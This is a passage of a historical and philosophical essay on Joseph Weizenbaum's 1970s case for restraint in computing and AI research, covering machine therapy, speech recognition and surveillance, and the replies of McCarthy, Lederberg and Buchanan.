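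This may well describe how officials behave, but it does not follow that nobody can be held to account. A legislature can make a general answerable for the mistakes of a targeting program he uses, even if he cannot explain how it works. But the general then has to decide, on very little evidence, how far to trust the program, and ELIZA's users faced the same difficulty.

Incomprehensibility also has degrees. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, yet airliners can be safe because engineers divide the work, specify how the parts must fit together and test the result. Weizenbaum later wrote, in a passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes, that even huge programs can be comprehensible if they are models of robust theories. This qualification makes his argument narrower and more useful. It counts against relying on large programs in fields such as war and diplomacy, where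 nobody has a robust theory and a full test may be impossible, but it hardly applies to a program like Mathlab.

The article offers little evidence for its argument. Weizenbaum gave no example of a particular bad decision that came from a program nobody understood. The one accident he documented was a programming error that destroyed 117 weather balloons on 11 September 1971. He warned that a similar error in a military system could launch nuclear missiles, and asserted that only censorship hid how often such errors had already happened with other weapons. The balloon accident is evidence that a small mistake can do a lot of damage at once, but not that the program was too complicated to understand.

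Weizenbaum's point about dependence may be the most important for the readiness argument. He thought that using a system for a long time could make people less able to correct it, rather than better at handling it, because they come to depend on it while the people who understood it leave. He feared that each generation would pass such systems on to the next, larger each time. People normally sift and renew what they inherit, but a society that can only add to its systems may be stuck with someone's old idea of what counts as a fact.

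### The computer scientist's responsibility

At the end of the article, Weizenbaum explained why he thought most of the harm computers might do depended less on what they could do than on the properties people attributed to them. The public had little choice but to rely on the computer profession's claims, which the press exaggerated. He concluded that computer scientists had a duty to be modest and to make the limits of their systems "brilliantly clear".

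Researchers could meet this demand for honesty without giving up any work. But Weizenbaum also wanted scientists to limit the work they took on because of the power of computers. He asked whether only governments and very large corporations could use gigantic computer systems, and whether they would use them mainly against people. He also asked whether speech recognition would be used mainly to spy on private conversations. He called such systems possibly, but not necessarily, evil.

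Weizenbaum's suspicion about speech recognition was too narrow, since many people now use it for dictation and captions. Eavesdroppers can use it too, so a scientist who refused to work on it in 1972 would have held back both uses. Weizenbaum gave no method for weighing one against the other.

Weizenbaum rejected the claim by some scientists that such systems were inevitable. He considered the argument "If I don't do it, someone else will" thoroughly immoral. Wiener, despite his own refusal in 1947, soon came to think that scientists could not suppress the new techniques.

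The two men were partly answering different questions. Someone else's willingness to do a harmful job doesn't make it right to do it oneself. But one scientist's refusal does not by itself prevent the harm, and Weizenbaum did not show that enough of his colleagues would refuse to make a difference. He told them that the fundamental question was "what shall I be?", and that he could answer it only for himself. He did not ask for a law or moratorium, and he did not set out which tasks computers should never be given until his 1976 book.

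## Weizenbaum's case for restraint, 1976

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum named work that he thought scientists should refuse. The magazine *Computers and People* (1976) reprinted the book's introduction and part of its preface in April. In the preface, Weizenbaum argues mainly that people differ from machines and that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can.

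Weizenbaum's argument about forbidden tasks separates him from Hubert Dreyfus, whom he criticised for debating only what computers can and cannot do. Weizenbaum did not believe that a computer could imitate a person in every respect, but he wanted a case for restraint that would still hold if he was wrong.

### Intelligence without a human life

Weizenbaum wrote that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. The Stanford AI researcher John McCarthy nevertheless took him to mean that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) denied this in *A Response to John McCarthy* and cited the page containing his original statement.

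Weizenbaum thought computers would have a different kind of intelligence from people because they would acquire it differently. People learn by growing up in human bodies among other people, which he called socialisation. A computer may also learn from experience, but it cannot have a person's experience, so he concluded that its intelligence must stay alien to ours in some human affairs. Today in Science History quotes the book's broader claim that no other organism, and certainly no computer, can confront human problems "in human terms".

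Weizenbaum wrote that the difference between human and machine socialisation was too obvious to ask about, and *Human-like Computers* remarks that he did not bother to describe it. He gave an example in a conversation from about the end of the 1990s, which Pörksen records in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*. Weizenbaum asks what it means to feel a hand on one's shoulder. The answer depends on whether the hand belongs, for example, to a friend at a funeral or to a policeman making an arrest. A programmer could list many such cases for a computer, but people recognise them without a list because they have felt grief and fear themselves.

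Weizenbaum concluded that since nobody yet had any way of making computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom" (quoted in *Wisdom and Machines*, Angus's 1979 review of the book). The University of St Andrews' lecture notes on the book, *What computers shouldn’t do*, give law cases, psychotherapy and the planning of battles as examples.

An alien intelligence might still decide some of these cases well. A human judge may have to sentence a man whose country, religion and work are all strange to her, and Weizenbaum himself thought that people only partly understand one another. If a judge may sentence someone she only partly understands, a critic of computer judges has to show that what the computer lacks matters to the sentence. It is easiest to show that the lack matters when the human relationship is part of the task, as in comforting someone, and harder when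 people care mainly about the result, as when a doctor looks for a tumour on an X-ray.

Weizenbaum also said that the limits on using computers are ethical, and that questions beginning with "can" would not settle them. But his argument about wisdom depends on the answer to such a question, because it assumes that nobody can make a computer wise. If someone found a way to do it, the argument as he worded it would no longer apply, and he would have to rely on his claim that a computer's intelligence must always be alien.

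### Instrumental reason

Weizenbaum called his last chapter "Against the Imperialism of Instrumental Reason". *Instrumental reason* is reasoning about the means to a given end without asking whether the end is good. Everybody needs it. An engineer uses it, for example, to work out the cheapest way to build a bridge. Weizenbaum objected to people who used or trusted no other kind of reason.

Weizenbaum gives an example from the Vietnam War, which the University of St Andrews notes summarise. Scientists who objected morally to the carpet bombing did not feel that their objection would be enough to stop it, so they helped the military find another way to fight by proposing the widespread use of landmines instead.

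The scientists could reply that landmines might kill fewer people than bombs, and that a moral objection might have achieved nothing. If so, they had a moral reason to compare the two weapons. Weizenbaum's example is still good, because once the scientists kept their objection to themselves, the only question left to discuss was which weapon worked better.

Weizenbaum blamed this habit on the prestige of science. In the introduction he compares science to a drug that has slowly become a poison, because people now think that only scientific knowledge is certain and that nothing else counts as knowledge. They once learned about their own societies from the theatre, for example, and now see it mostly as entertainment. They treat a conflict between races, or between a government and its people, as a failure of communication that experts can repair with better information. He quotes the political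 philosopher Hannah Arendt, who said the Pentagon's policymakers had "an utterly irrational confidence in the calculability of reality".

Weizenbaum did not oppose science as such. In his response to McCarthy, he wrote that any system of thought impoverishes people's view of life when they take it to be the only legitimate one, and he gave science, the computer metaphor, religion and political dogma as examples.

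Weizenbaum (1975) had already attacked an example of this by the computer scientist Herbert Simon. Simon proposed that an ant is quite simple and that its path looks complicated mainly because the ground is complicated. He then replaced "ant" with "man" and said he believed the hypothesis held even for the whole man. His evidence came largely from laboratory studies in which people memorised things, learned concepts or solved puzzles that replace digits with letters. Weizenbaum objected that Simon had made a person's whole inner life irrelevant to his behaviour by changing one word. Simon's evidence may well show that people solve puzzles in a simple way, but few would expect it to explain why someone forgives a brother or leaves a marriage.

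If Weizenbaum was right about instrumental reason, society is unready in an important way, because its experts can find out whether a computer system works but no longer habitually ask whether anyone should want it. Angus thought Weizenbaum explained the effects of this way of thinking but not why it prevailed. He mentioned one possible explanation from the philosophers of the Frankfurt School, who argued that a market makes unlike things comparable by putting a price on everything, and that people who live by exchange come to dismiss whatever they cannot count. Angus also wondered what idea of judgement Weizenbaum would put in place of calculation.

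These gaps matter to anyone who wants to hold back AI until society's judgement improves. If the market is the cause, pausing computer research would not address it, and without an account of good judgement, it would be unclear when to end the pause.

### The debt to Mumford

In the introduction, Weizenbaum lists several writers who had already expressed grave concern about the unchecked advance of science and technology, starting with Lewis Mumford. Mumford was an American historian and critic who wrote about cities and machines, and the two men corresponded.

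In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), Mumford argued that the clock, not the steam engine, was the key machine of the industrial age. Weizenbaum took this up in his opening chapter. Once people had clocks, they began to eat when the clock showed mealtime instead of when they felt hungry. They had replaced their own experience with an abstract measurement centuries before anyone built a computer. Mumford later described the workers who built the pyramids as a machine made of human parts. Similarly, Weizenbaum wrote in his preface that people had begun to remake the world in the image of the computer long before electronic computers existed.

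The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*, an essay on the book, portrays Weizenbaum as a cranky and rather lonely prophet. He may have been lonely among his colleagues at MIT, but his general argument belonged to a tradition already about forty years old. He came to see the reactions to ELIZA as a symptom of the deeper problems that writers in that tradition had described. Angus thought he had added something they could not, because a computer scientist could show in detail how a machine embodies instrumental reason. A computer carries out a procedure exactly, without evaluating whether it is worth carrying out.

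Though useful to a historian, the clock is an awkward example for an advocate of restraint, since hardly anyone would want to give clocks up. Weizenbaum had an answer, telling McCarthy that he did not idealise primitive life and that nobody could reverse history. He wanted people to recognise what they lost through their commitment to technology, and to look for ways to reduce the losses they found too great.

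### The public's misjudgements

In the introduction, Weizenbaum recalls the well-educated people who overrated ELIZA, and repeats his 1972 view that what people believe about computers matters more than what computers can do. He concludes that if the public's beliefs are wildly wrong, its decisions "are bound to be misguided and often wrong". Some accounts of the debate credit him with a more dramatic version of this argument, that people would make dreadful misjudgements about AI.

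He also explained why people would overrate computers in particular. Most people have no idea how a computer works, so unless they are as sceptical as an audience watching a magician, they can explain its intellectual feats only by comparing it with their own minds. The comparison misleads them because human abilities occur together. A person who could talk as ELIZA did could also do much more, such as remember the conversation and understand a joke about it, so people who see a machine do the one thing assume that it can do the others.

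This explains a first impression well, but it does not show that the impression lasts. A person who could divide large numbers quickly would seem very clever, but people do not think a pocket calculator is wise for doing the same, because they have used enough calculators to know what else to expect from them. Weizenbaum would need to show that people are slower to learn what to expect from machines that talk, or that they make serious decisions before they have learned it.

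Overrating a program may lead a hospital to let it treat patients unsupervised, or a parliament to ban it out of fear. So the public's misjudgements do not by themselves favour restraint, since they could equally lead people to restrain the wrong things. In the introduction, Weizenbaum drew a modest conclusion from them, asking what responsibility scientists have when they make their work public.

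### Work that ought to disgust people

Late in the book, Weizenbaum describes two classes of computer work that he thought scientists should renounce. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes both descriptions. One class is work that ought to cause "feelings of disgust in every civilized person" at the mere thought of it. His example was a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to a computer, which he regarded as an attack on life.

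Downes agrees that people should debate the ethics of science but finds the basis for Weizenbaum's criteria weak. Disgust is an unreliable guide. Surgeons now implant electrodes in the brains of some paralysed patients to let them control a computer, and researchers developed these implants partly through experiments on animals. Many people would call that work humane. The words "every civilized person" make the test worse, because Weizenbaum could dismiss anyone who feels no disgust as uncivilised.

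Weizenbaum put machine psychotherapy in the same class, but here he gave reasons that do not depend on disgust. The psychoanalyst Kenneth Colby and two colleagues had written in 1966 that a single computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour, which they intended for mental hospitals short of therapists. In 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of booths, like telephone booths, where people could talk to a computer therapist for a few dollars a session.

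Weizenbaum had thought that one person could help another with an emotional problem only by sharing the other's experience of it and recognising it through empathy. Colby and his colleagues described the therapist as an information processor who follows decision rules. Weizenbaum asked how a psychiatrist who saw himself that way must see his patient.

McCarthy saw no objection to machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that cutting into the frontal lobes also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what the patient loses in such a cure. He said that many surgeons, after years of seeing patients mainly as objects to cut and sew, come to see everybody as an object, including themselves. A surgeon needs some of this detachment to operate. But Weizenbaum thought that nobody should ever encourage a patient to see himself as a mere object, and he feared that therapy by computer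 would necessarily do so.

The objection about empathy would fail if patients recovered without it. The fear about patients' image of themselves is harder to dismiss, since a patient might feel better and still think less of himself. But this is an empirical claim, and Weizenbaum gave no evidence from patients. His comparison with surgery concerns its effect on surgeons, not patients. It is also unclear why confiding in a machine should make someone feel like an object when writing in a diary does not. The danger seems greater if a hospital assigns the machine to poor patients and keeps its human therapists for rich ones, because the poor patients would have good reason to think the hospital valued them less.

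Besides worrying about individual patients, Weizenbaum believed that machine therapy would spread an image of human beings that would be "prohibitively costly to human culture". A trial comparing patients' symptoms before and after treatment could not detect that kind of harm, so his belief is hard to support or refute.

### Speech recognition

The other kind of work Weizenbaum wanted scientists to renounce has irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee. He thought scientists should approach such work with great caution, and pursue it only if it met a pressing human need that people could not easily meet in another way. His example was automatic speech recognition.

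He began by asking what it was for. Its supporters told him that doctors could dictate their medical notes to a computer. Weizenbaum answered that this would need an enormous machine. According to *And finally …*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, he argued that the machine might cost too much even for a large hospital. He thought medicine had more urgent uses for the money and the talent.

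He then examined the project's funding. The chief sponsor was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. ARPA's *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* support this account, recording a meeting in Washington on 13 November 1975 where an Air Force major from the agency welcomed people working on speech understanding for ARPA and other parts of the Department. Weizenbaum wrote that the Navy hoped to control its ships by voice, and that the sponsor therefore saw the project as "a long step toward a fully automated battlefield".

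Finally, he returned to a question he had raised in 1972 about what else the owners of such a machine would do with it. He expected that only governments and perhaps a few very large corporations could afford one, and that they would use it to listen to telephone calls. Tapping a telephone took a lot of labour because somebody had to listen to each conversation. A machine that recognised speech could discard the dull conversations and pass on transcripts of the rest.

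McCarthy accused him of saying that the Defense Department supported the research in order to snoop. Weizenbaum denied this. He had reported the department's own purpose, which was military, and had added his opinion that snooping would follow. To support that opinion, he cited a *New York Times* report of 31 August 1975 that the National Security Agency intercepted virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone communications leaving the United States and used computers to sort them. He thought that only technical difficulties had kept telephone calls out of this operation, and that speech recognition would remove those difficulties.

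The weakest of his reasons is the claim about the battlefield, because a captain who steers a ship by voice is still giving the orders. Voice control might replace the sailors who carried them out, but not the captain's judgement. The technology was also a distant prospect in 1976. In *Military and government applications of human-machine communication by voice*, Weinstein (1995) still thought that some military uses would need further advances.

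Weizenbaum's argument from cost depends on the machines staying expensive. If they became cheap, hospitals could afford them, and governments and large corporations would no longer be the only buyers. But cheap machines would make his fear of eavesdropping more serious, since a government could then listen to everyone, and so could many other people. He was right to separate who could afford the machine from what it could do, but he seems not to have considered that a lower price would weaken one of his objections and strengthen another.

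Weizenbaum's best evidence against speech recognition concerns surveillance. An agency that already sorted telexes by computer would probably want to sort telephone calls in the same way. But he inferred too quickly that only technical limits prevented this, since laws and courts can also restrict wiretapping. The harm he feared therefore depends on the society that has the technology. Speech recognition might be mostly a convenience for doctors in a country that controls its intelligence agencies well, but it would give a dictatorship a way to find dissidents.

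Weizenbaum clearly foresaw the main side effect of speech recognition, so it is a better example of irreversibility than of unforeseeable side effects. Once researchers publish a method that works, people will still know it even if a government bans its use. The same is true of almost any discovery, including the microscope, which he had used in 1972 to show how far an invention's effects can reach. Without his requirement of a pressing need, he would therefore have to renounce most of science.

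### Whether society can still adapt

After the speech case, Weizenbaum came as close as he did anywhere in the book to arguing that society is not ready. He wrote that societies used to cope with the harmful effects of inventions by reorganising themselves. Crowded cities could spread into the countryside, and people could escape the worst of England's industrial revolution by emigrating to America. He thought societies could no longer rely on this, because some new technologies might require changes that no society could make, and failure might destroy all life. He concluded that scientists could no longer excuse themselves by trusting society to repair whatever damage they did.

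Nuclear weapons fit this description well, because no society can reorganise itself after a war that has killed everyone. Listening machines are a poor fit, since a society that suffers from too much surveillance survives and can pass laws against it. The United States was adapting to computers at the time. The issue of Computers and People that carried Weizenbaum's introduction also reported that the National Bureau of Standards was helping federal agencies estimate the cost of complying with the Privacy Act of 1974, which had taken effect the previous September. The Act dealt with agencies' personal records, so it did not address eavesdropping, but it shows that legislators could respond to a danger from computers before it became a catastrophe.

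In another argument from the book, quoted in The New Republic, Weizenbaum wrote that the computer had been used "to conserve America's social and political institutions", although many people thought of it as revolutionary. By the middle of the century, these institutions faced growing demands that might have forced them to change radically or collapse. Computers allowed them to handle the load and carry on much as before.

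In Weizenbaum's account, computers save institutions from having to adapt at all, whereas the usual complaint is that institutions adapt to technology too slowly. If he is right, restraint would push institutions to reform as well as give them time. But nobody can observe what those institutions would have done without computers. A welfare office with too many claims might have given local communities more control, or it might have hired more clerks.

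### Judgements that bind only himself

After saying what he found disgusting and what he found dangerous, Weizenbaum admitted that his judgements had "no moral force except on myself", a phrase Downes also quotes. He did not intend to tell other people which projects to take on, but he urged them to think about the consequences of their work, including its effect on their own characters.

This is in tension with his appeal to what every civilised person ought to feel, but his response to McCarthy helps to explain it. Weizenbaum had remarked that people with a firm sense of themselves need not ask how to act. McCarthy found something menacing in this because he thought it would take a priesthood to apply it. Weizenbaum answered that he meant the opposite. He did not believe that people needed experts to guide them on moral questions, and he evidently did not want to become one.

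His reasons may still persuade people who do not accept his authority. Anyone who dislikes mass surveillance, for example, has a reason to hesitate before working on a listening machine. But the admission determines the kind of restraint he could ask for. The New Republic describes his politics as one of refusal and quotes his demand that scientists "learn to say 'No!'" He did not propose a law against speech recognition or a committee to decide which research was too dangerous.

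Personal refusal has an advantage over a ban because it does not depend on the institutions whose judgement is in doubt. A programmer can turn down a project even if his government is foolish, though a single refusal will seldom stop the project. Weizenbaum placed his hope in teachers, who he thought should show their students what it is to be a whole person. That would take at least a generation, and ARPA was already funding AI research.

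### "Not yet" and "never"

The table sorts Weizenbaum's reasons for restraint by how long each would apply and by whether it concerns machines, society or something else. Weizenbaum himself did not separate the temporary reasons from the permanent ones.

| Weizenbaum's reason | How long it would hold | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to make computers wise | Until somebody does | Machines |
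| A computer has not lived a human life | Always | Machines |
| Coupling an animal's brain to a computer is an attack on life | Always | The act itself |
| Machine therapy leads patients to see themselves as objects | Always, in his view | Patients and human culture |
| Nobody understands the largest programs | Until programmers base them on sound theories | Machines and their makers |
| Speech recognition costs too much to help hospitals | Until the price falls | Machines |
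| Governments would use speech recognition to eavesdrop | Until laws reliably prevent it | Society |
| The public wildly misjudges what computers can do | Until people understand them better | Society |
| Society can no longer absorb the harm that inventions do | Until society regains that ability, if it can | Society |

Only Weizenbaum's reasons about eavesdropping, public misjudgement and society's power to adapt concern whether society is ready for AI. They are serious, but his main conclusion does not depend on them. He wrote that only humans ought to attempt certain acts of thought, however intelligent machines become, an objection that would remain even with a wiser public and better laws.

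Weizenbaum's reason about wisdom is the hardest to classify as a case for either temporary or permanent restraint. He used the word "now" twice in that sentence, which suggests he was asking people to wait. But if wisdom comes only from living a human life, no computer will ever have it, and the restraint would be permanent. He may have chosen the cautious wording because it was enough for his purpose, since a reader in 1976 could agree that existing computers were not wise without taking a view on what computers might become.

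In another sense the whole book is about society. Weizenbaum says in the preface that it is only nominally about computers, and Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) writes in *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason* that Weizenbaum did not see himself as a critic of computers and AI. Weizenbaum thought people had lost confidence in every kind of judgement except calculation, which is a grave form of unreadiness. But he traced this loss to causes much older than the computer and did not suggest that it would pass if researchers waited.

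Weizenbaum later told Pörksen that machines as intelligent as people, if they were possible at all, were many generations away, and that there was little point in debating whether anyone could build them. But the idea that a human being is nothing more than a machine was already spreading, and he thought it dangerous because people who deny the humanity of others find it easier to commit atrocities against them. A moratorium on AI research would not stop anyone from believing or teaching that idea. Weizenbaum argued against it, and said he would have liked to delete the phrase "nothing other than" from every scientific text.

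## How AI researchers answered Weizenbaum, 1976 to 1986

AI researchers began to answer Joseph Weizenbaum in March 1976, mostly by e-mail. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and directed Stanford University's AI laboratory, wrote the harshest review, "An Unreasonable Book", and sent a draft to colleagues. Weizenbaum responded on 16 April. Two days later McCarthy replied and challenged him to a debate.

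Both men were writing about the draft, and McCarthy warned that his further changes to it might make some of Weizenbaum's points puzzling to new readers. In September, Weizenbaum and Buchanan (1976) corresponded about a Stanford memo that would reprint several of the reviews. Weizenbaum remarked that McCarthy seemed reluctant to change his review or, as Weizenbaum preferred to put it, to correct it.

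### Concessions and corrections

Part of the quarrel was political. McCarthy's draft traced the style and assumptions of Weizenbaum's book to the New Left, and warned outsiders that struggles over jobs at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum compared the remark about the New Left to calling someone a "pinko" and called the one about MIT indecent. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) agreed to reword the remark about MIT, and to drop the sentence about the New Left unless he could make the point more clearly. He refused to stop defending the Defense Department as long as Weizenbaum attacked it, because he thought the country suffered when its scientists became estranged from its defence.

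McCarthy also admitted that he had been wrong to call science the main source of knowledge, after Weizenbaum asked whether science was how McCarthy knew who his father was. He now claimed only that science is the main reliable source of *general* knowledge, including knowledge of human behaviour. He added that science is slow, that in some areas its present theories may be worse than common sense, and that he was still not satisfied with his wording.

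This concession helps advocates of restraint a little. People often have to decide about an invention before anyone has a good theory of what it will do to them. If common sense is sometimes the better guide in such cases, critics may deserve a hearing even when they cannot prove that the invention will cause harm.

Weizenbaum granted McCarthy's point that if nobody should do a task, computers should not do it either. Otherwise he mostly corrected McCarthy's reading of his book. For example, he denied having said that researchers should give up on a problem they had not solved in twenty years, and quoted a passage in which he had said nearly the opposite. McCarthy accepted that the passage was there, but replied that Weizenbaum often took back claims he had made in the book, and that this inconsistency was one of its major faults.

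McCarthy also answered Weizenbaum's attack on instrumental reason. When the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a computer program and gets wrong answers, he wrote, people should blame the assumptions, not logic. This seems right but incomplete, because Weizenbaum had complained that people who trust a calculation stop examining what went into it, and sound logic does not prevent that.

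### Machine therapy and speech recognition

McCarthy saw no objection to a machine therapist that cured people. Weizenbaum retorted that a lobotomy also "cures", and McCarthy answered that a lobotomy cures nobody if it destroys essential parts of the personality. On this view, the usual medical questions about whether a treatment works and what else it does to the patient are enough to rule out lobotomy, without a special moral category. McCarthy was willing to judge machine therapy the same way.

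McCarthy also thought that work on a computer therapist was premature until people understood the mind better, and he knew of no program he would support. So neither he nor Weizenbaum wanted patients to use a computer therapist in 1976. McCarthy wanted better theory and a medical trial first, whereas Weizenbaum doubted that a machine could cure anyone in a full enough sense of the word.

Such a trial could have tested some of Weizenbaum's fear. He expected patients to start seeing themselves as objects. Researchers could have asked patients about this after several months with a machine and compared their answers with those of patients who had seen a person. If the two groups had answered alike, only his fear for human culture at large would have remained.

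Weizenbaum's deeper reason was that a computer would lack human experience. McCarthy countered that people who are both deaf and blind still develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. His example shows that people can understand the world without a large part of the usual human experience. But a deaf and blind child still has a human body, feels hunger and is comforted by touch, so the example leaves open whether a machine could understand the world without any human experience.

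Weizenbaum and McCarthy made less progress on speech recognition. Weizenbaum denied having said that the Defense Department paid for the research in order to snoop, and he called the accusation "biased, baseless, false", which were McCarthy's own words. McCarthy did not return to the accusation in his reply. He listed the morality of the speech research among the questions for a debate, so he still had not stated his objection to Weizenbaum's actual prediction, that large organisations would snoop once they had the technology.

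### "Obscene" research and the power to stop it

Weizenbaum had called some projects obscene, among them machine therapy. McCarthy asked him to define the term and to say how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of obscenity. He also asked Weizenbaum to explain the difference using the examples of the linguist Noam Chomsky, whose work Weizenbaum respected in his book, and the AI researcher Roger Schank, who was trying to make computers understand stories.

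McCarthy mainly feared what other people would do with the word "obscene". Once people regard a project as obscene, he argued, they begin to ask how to prevent it. He noted that Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists whose members he called thugs, had already made proposals of this kind. He also believed that the technology assessment movement, which wanted governments to study the effects of new technologies in advance, sought "power of approval" over scientific work, and that Weizenbaum was helping it. He asked whether scientists should worry about what might follow if Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, read Weizenbaum's attack on those who "prattle on" about knowledge for its own sake. In the published review, he warned that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites authoritarian abuse.

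Weizenbaum thought this said more about McCarthy than about the book. He wrote that people so committed to technology could not conceive of a discussion of reason that was not also about power. He said that the views he found dangerous should be discussed, "not suppressed". (McCarthy replied that he simply did not understand the phrase "the dogmatic coupling of reason to power".)

McCarthy was right that "obscene" would make a very bad legal standard, because officials would have to apply it to people who disagree about what it means. But Weizenbaum had not asked anybody to forbid anything. He could reasonably use the word as a private standard, which can be vague without doing much harm because it binds only the person who holds it. If critics had to define their terms well enough for a statute before speaking, moral discussion of research could hardly begin.

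Weizenbaum had written that men could choose safe cars, decent television and decent housing for everyone instead of the technology they had. McCarthy also pointed out that this assumed answers to questions about economics, social justice, good taste and perhaps the proper role of government. A committee that decided which research society needed would have to answer the same questions, and its members might be no wiser about them than the scientists.

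McCarthy proposed that he and Weizenbaum debate Weizenbaum's book at MIT, leaving out the Defense Department, academic politics and the intellectual sources of either man's views. He suggested questions such as whether a computer could understand humans and whether the idea of obscenity could apply to research at all. He offered to defend AI research if anyone attacked it, but supposed that they could agree beforehand that it was "proceeding reasonably if not optimally". A few paragraphs earlier, he had asked Weizenbaum whether support for AI research should continue. Agreeing on the answer in advance would have excluded from the debate the question of restraint, which Weizenbaum had called for in the book.

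### Lederberg on picking the dangerous inventions

Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, gave the reply that bears most directly on readiness. He had helped create Dendral, the chemistry program that Weizenbaum admired. *The New York Times Book Review* asked him for a review and accepted it, but as far as he knew never printed it. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Lederberg accepted the premise that worries advocates of restraint, writing that history is not reassuring about what happens when irrational people gain more power.

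Lederberg wrote that people could still argue about the case against Gutenberg, Galileo and Faraday, to say nothing of Oppenheimer, who directed the building of the atomic bomb. If centuries of hindsight have not settled whether printing or electricity was a mistake, nobody should be confident of identifying the next dangerous invention in advance. Lederberg therefore did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in his own ability to do it.

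His example was speech recognition, which he agreed might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible and end the privacy of the telephone. He also thought it might free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. Both changes would strain social institutions, and he thought it important that somebody warn of them, but he did not think a warning was enough to justify stopping the work.

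Lederberg's forecast has held up better than Weizenbaum's recommendation. A University of St Andrews slide on the case ends with the words "Sorry Joe, AI is out there". The technology did arrive, but that does not show that Weizenbaum was wrong about wiretapping, which is much harder to observe than dictation.

Lederberg found one of Weizenbaum's arguments persuasive, that compassion and judgement need a lifetime's experience of being human, and in particular of having shared love. In the first version of his response, which he e-mailed to McCarthy on 19 March, Lederberg (1976) wrote that people who deify machines "deserve the human sacrifices" that may follow from neglecting their moral responsibilities. Weizenbaum, who had been a Jewish child in Nazi Germany, pointed out a reading Lederberg had not intended, and Lederberg changed the sentence. In the later version, Lederberg (1976) warned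 that handing moral decisions to machines, or to "super-human abstractions", could bring about another holocaust.

That version also adds a paragraph on machine therapy. Lederberg asked whether ELIZA's users were really confused, or whether many of them found it useful while knowing that they were at best talking to themselves. He also asked whether anyone could show that such therapy worked and was worth its cost. He was sceptical, but thought the evidence was too anecdotal to justify dismissing the idea. He argued that patients do much of the work in psychotherapy themselves, and that a machine might help them do it, as a book can.

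Lederberg rejected Weizenbaum's fear that seeing people as machines makes atrocities easier. He argued that the most savage tyrants he could find in history, including the Nazis, had never doubted that human beings possess a special life force, but thought that one people or creed had more of it. This is a fair reply about the Nazis, but he overlooked Stalin's government, which was officially materialist and killed millions of its own citizens.

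### Whether the unready can choose restraint

Lederberg's doubt strengthens the objection that people who lack the judgement to use AI safely may also lack the judgement to restrain it. Even if forbidding AI is simpler than managing it, someone still has to decide what to forbid.

How serious this is depends on how badly people choose and how much is at stake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 out of 100 research projects are dangerous, and that a panel has an 80% chance of judging any project correctly. The panel will stop 4 of the dangerous projects and 19 of the 95 harmless ones. The bans are worthwhile only if the average disaster they prevent is more than 4.75 times (19 ÷ 4) as bad as the average harmless project is good.

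If the panel had no judgement and drew 23 projects by lot, it would on average stop about one dangerous project and 22 harmless ones. To justify the bans, a disaster would then have to be 19 times as bad as a harmless project is good. Poor judgement therefore makes selective bans much harder to justify. Lederberg would probably win the argument if the danger were surveillance or bad therapy. But nuclear war may be more than 19 times as bad as a harmless project is good, and people who cannot tell which projects are dangerous might do best to slow down all of them.

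The objection applies mainly to suppressing particular inventions. It is weaker against a general slowdown, which does not require predicting which project will cause the harm. But a general slowdown holds back far more harmless work, so its advocates need to show that the possible disaster is very large.

Lederberg's doubt that anyone can recognise a dangerous invention in advance also applies to safe ones, so it gives no reason to assume that research should go ahead. He wanted to rely on experience, letting programs grow too complex for any author to write out in detail and treating each one as an experiment that people should trust only after seeing how it performed. This is sensible for a chemistry program but, as Wiener had already explained, not for one that launches missiles.

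A government can lift a mistaken ban, but few people notice the harm caused by the delay. Lederberg attributed much of the delay in understanding DNA, which turned out to be remarkably simple, to the old belief that chemistry could never explain how cells reproduce. That belief held back research without any law, and nobody can say which patients would have benefited from an earlier discovery.

The objection was being tested in practice in biology at the time. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, asked for a halt to the riskier experiments. A board of local residents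 with no stake in the research heard months of testimony and recommended in early 1977 that the research go ahead with some extra precautions.

These people imposed a restraint, learned more and then relaxed it. Lederberg can point out that they had chosen the wrong danger, because the feared epidemics never came and the government later loosened its rules considerably. But the mistake only delayed some laboratories by a few years. People with imperfect judgement can therefore restrain research tolerably well if they stop it for a limited time and have to give reasons before going on. It helped that the question was narrow. A resident can ask whether a germ might escape from a laboratory, but would find it much harder to judge whether a machine will change how people think of themselves.

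Weizenbaum's personal refusal avoids most of the problem, because if one scientist wrongly turns down a harmless project, others can still take it up.

### Buchanan's demand for reasons

Bruce Buchanan, another of Dendral's creators, wrote the review that Weizenbaum liked best. Weizenbaum told him that it was deep enough to deserve a careful answer, which he would not have time to write. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, condensed the book into an argument of three lines:

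1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience does not fit into language.
3. Therefore it is wrong to make computers perform tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan thought the first line was harder to apply than it looked, because people sometimes want others to ignore who they are, as when they vote. One could add blind marking of examinations, which protects students because the marker knows nothing about them. A computer's lack of information about the whole person might therefore be an advantage in some official decisions, and the argument needs another premise to identify the decisions in which it is an insult.

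He also warned that a reader could push the argument until the worst human decision-maker seems better than the best possible program. He found it more credible that programs are more dangerous when poor managers use them than when competent ones do. By the test he drew from the book, a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. The program becomes less dangerous if it can show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions.

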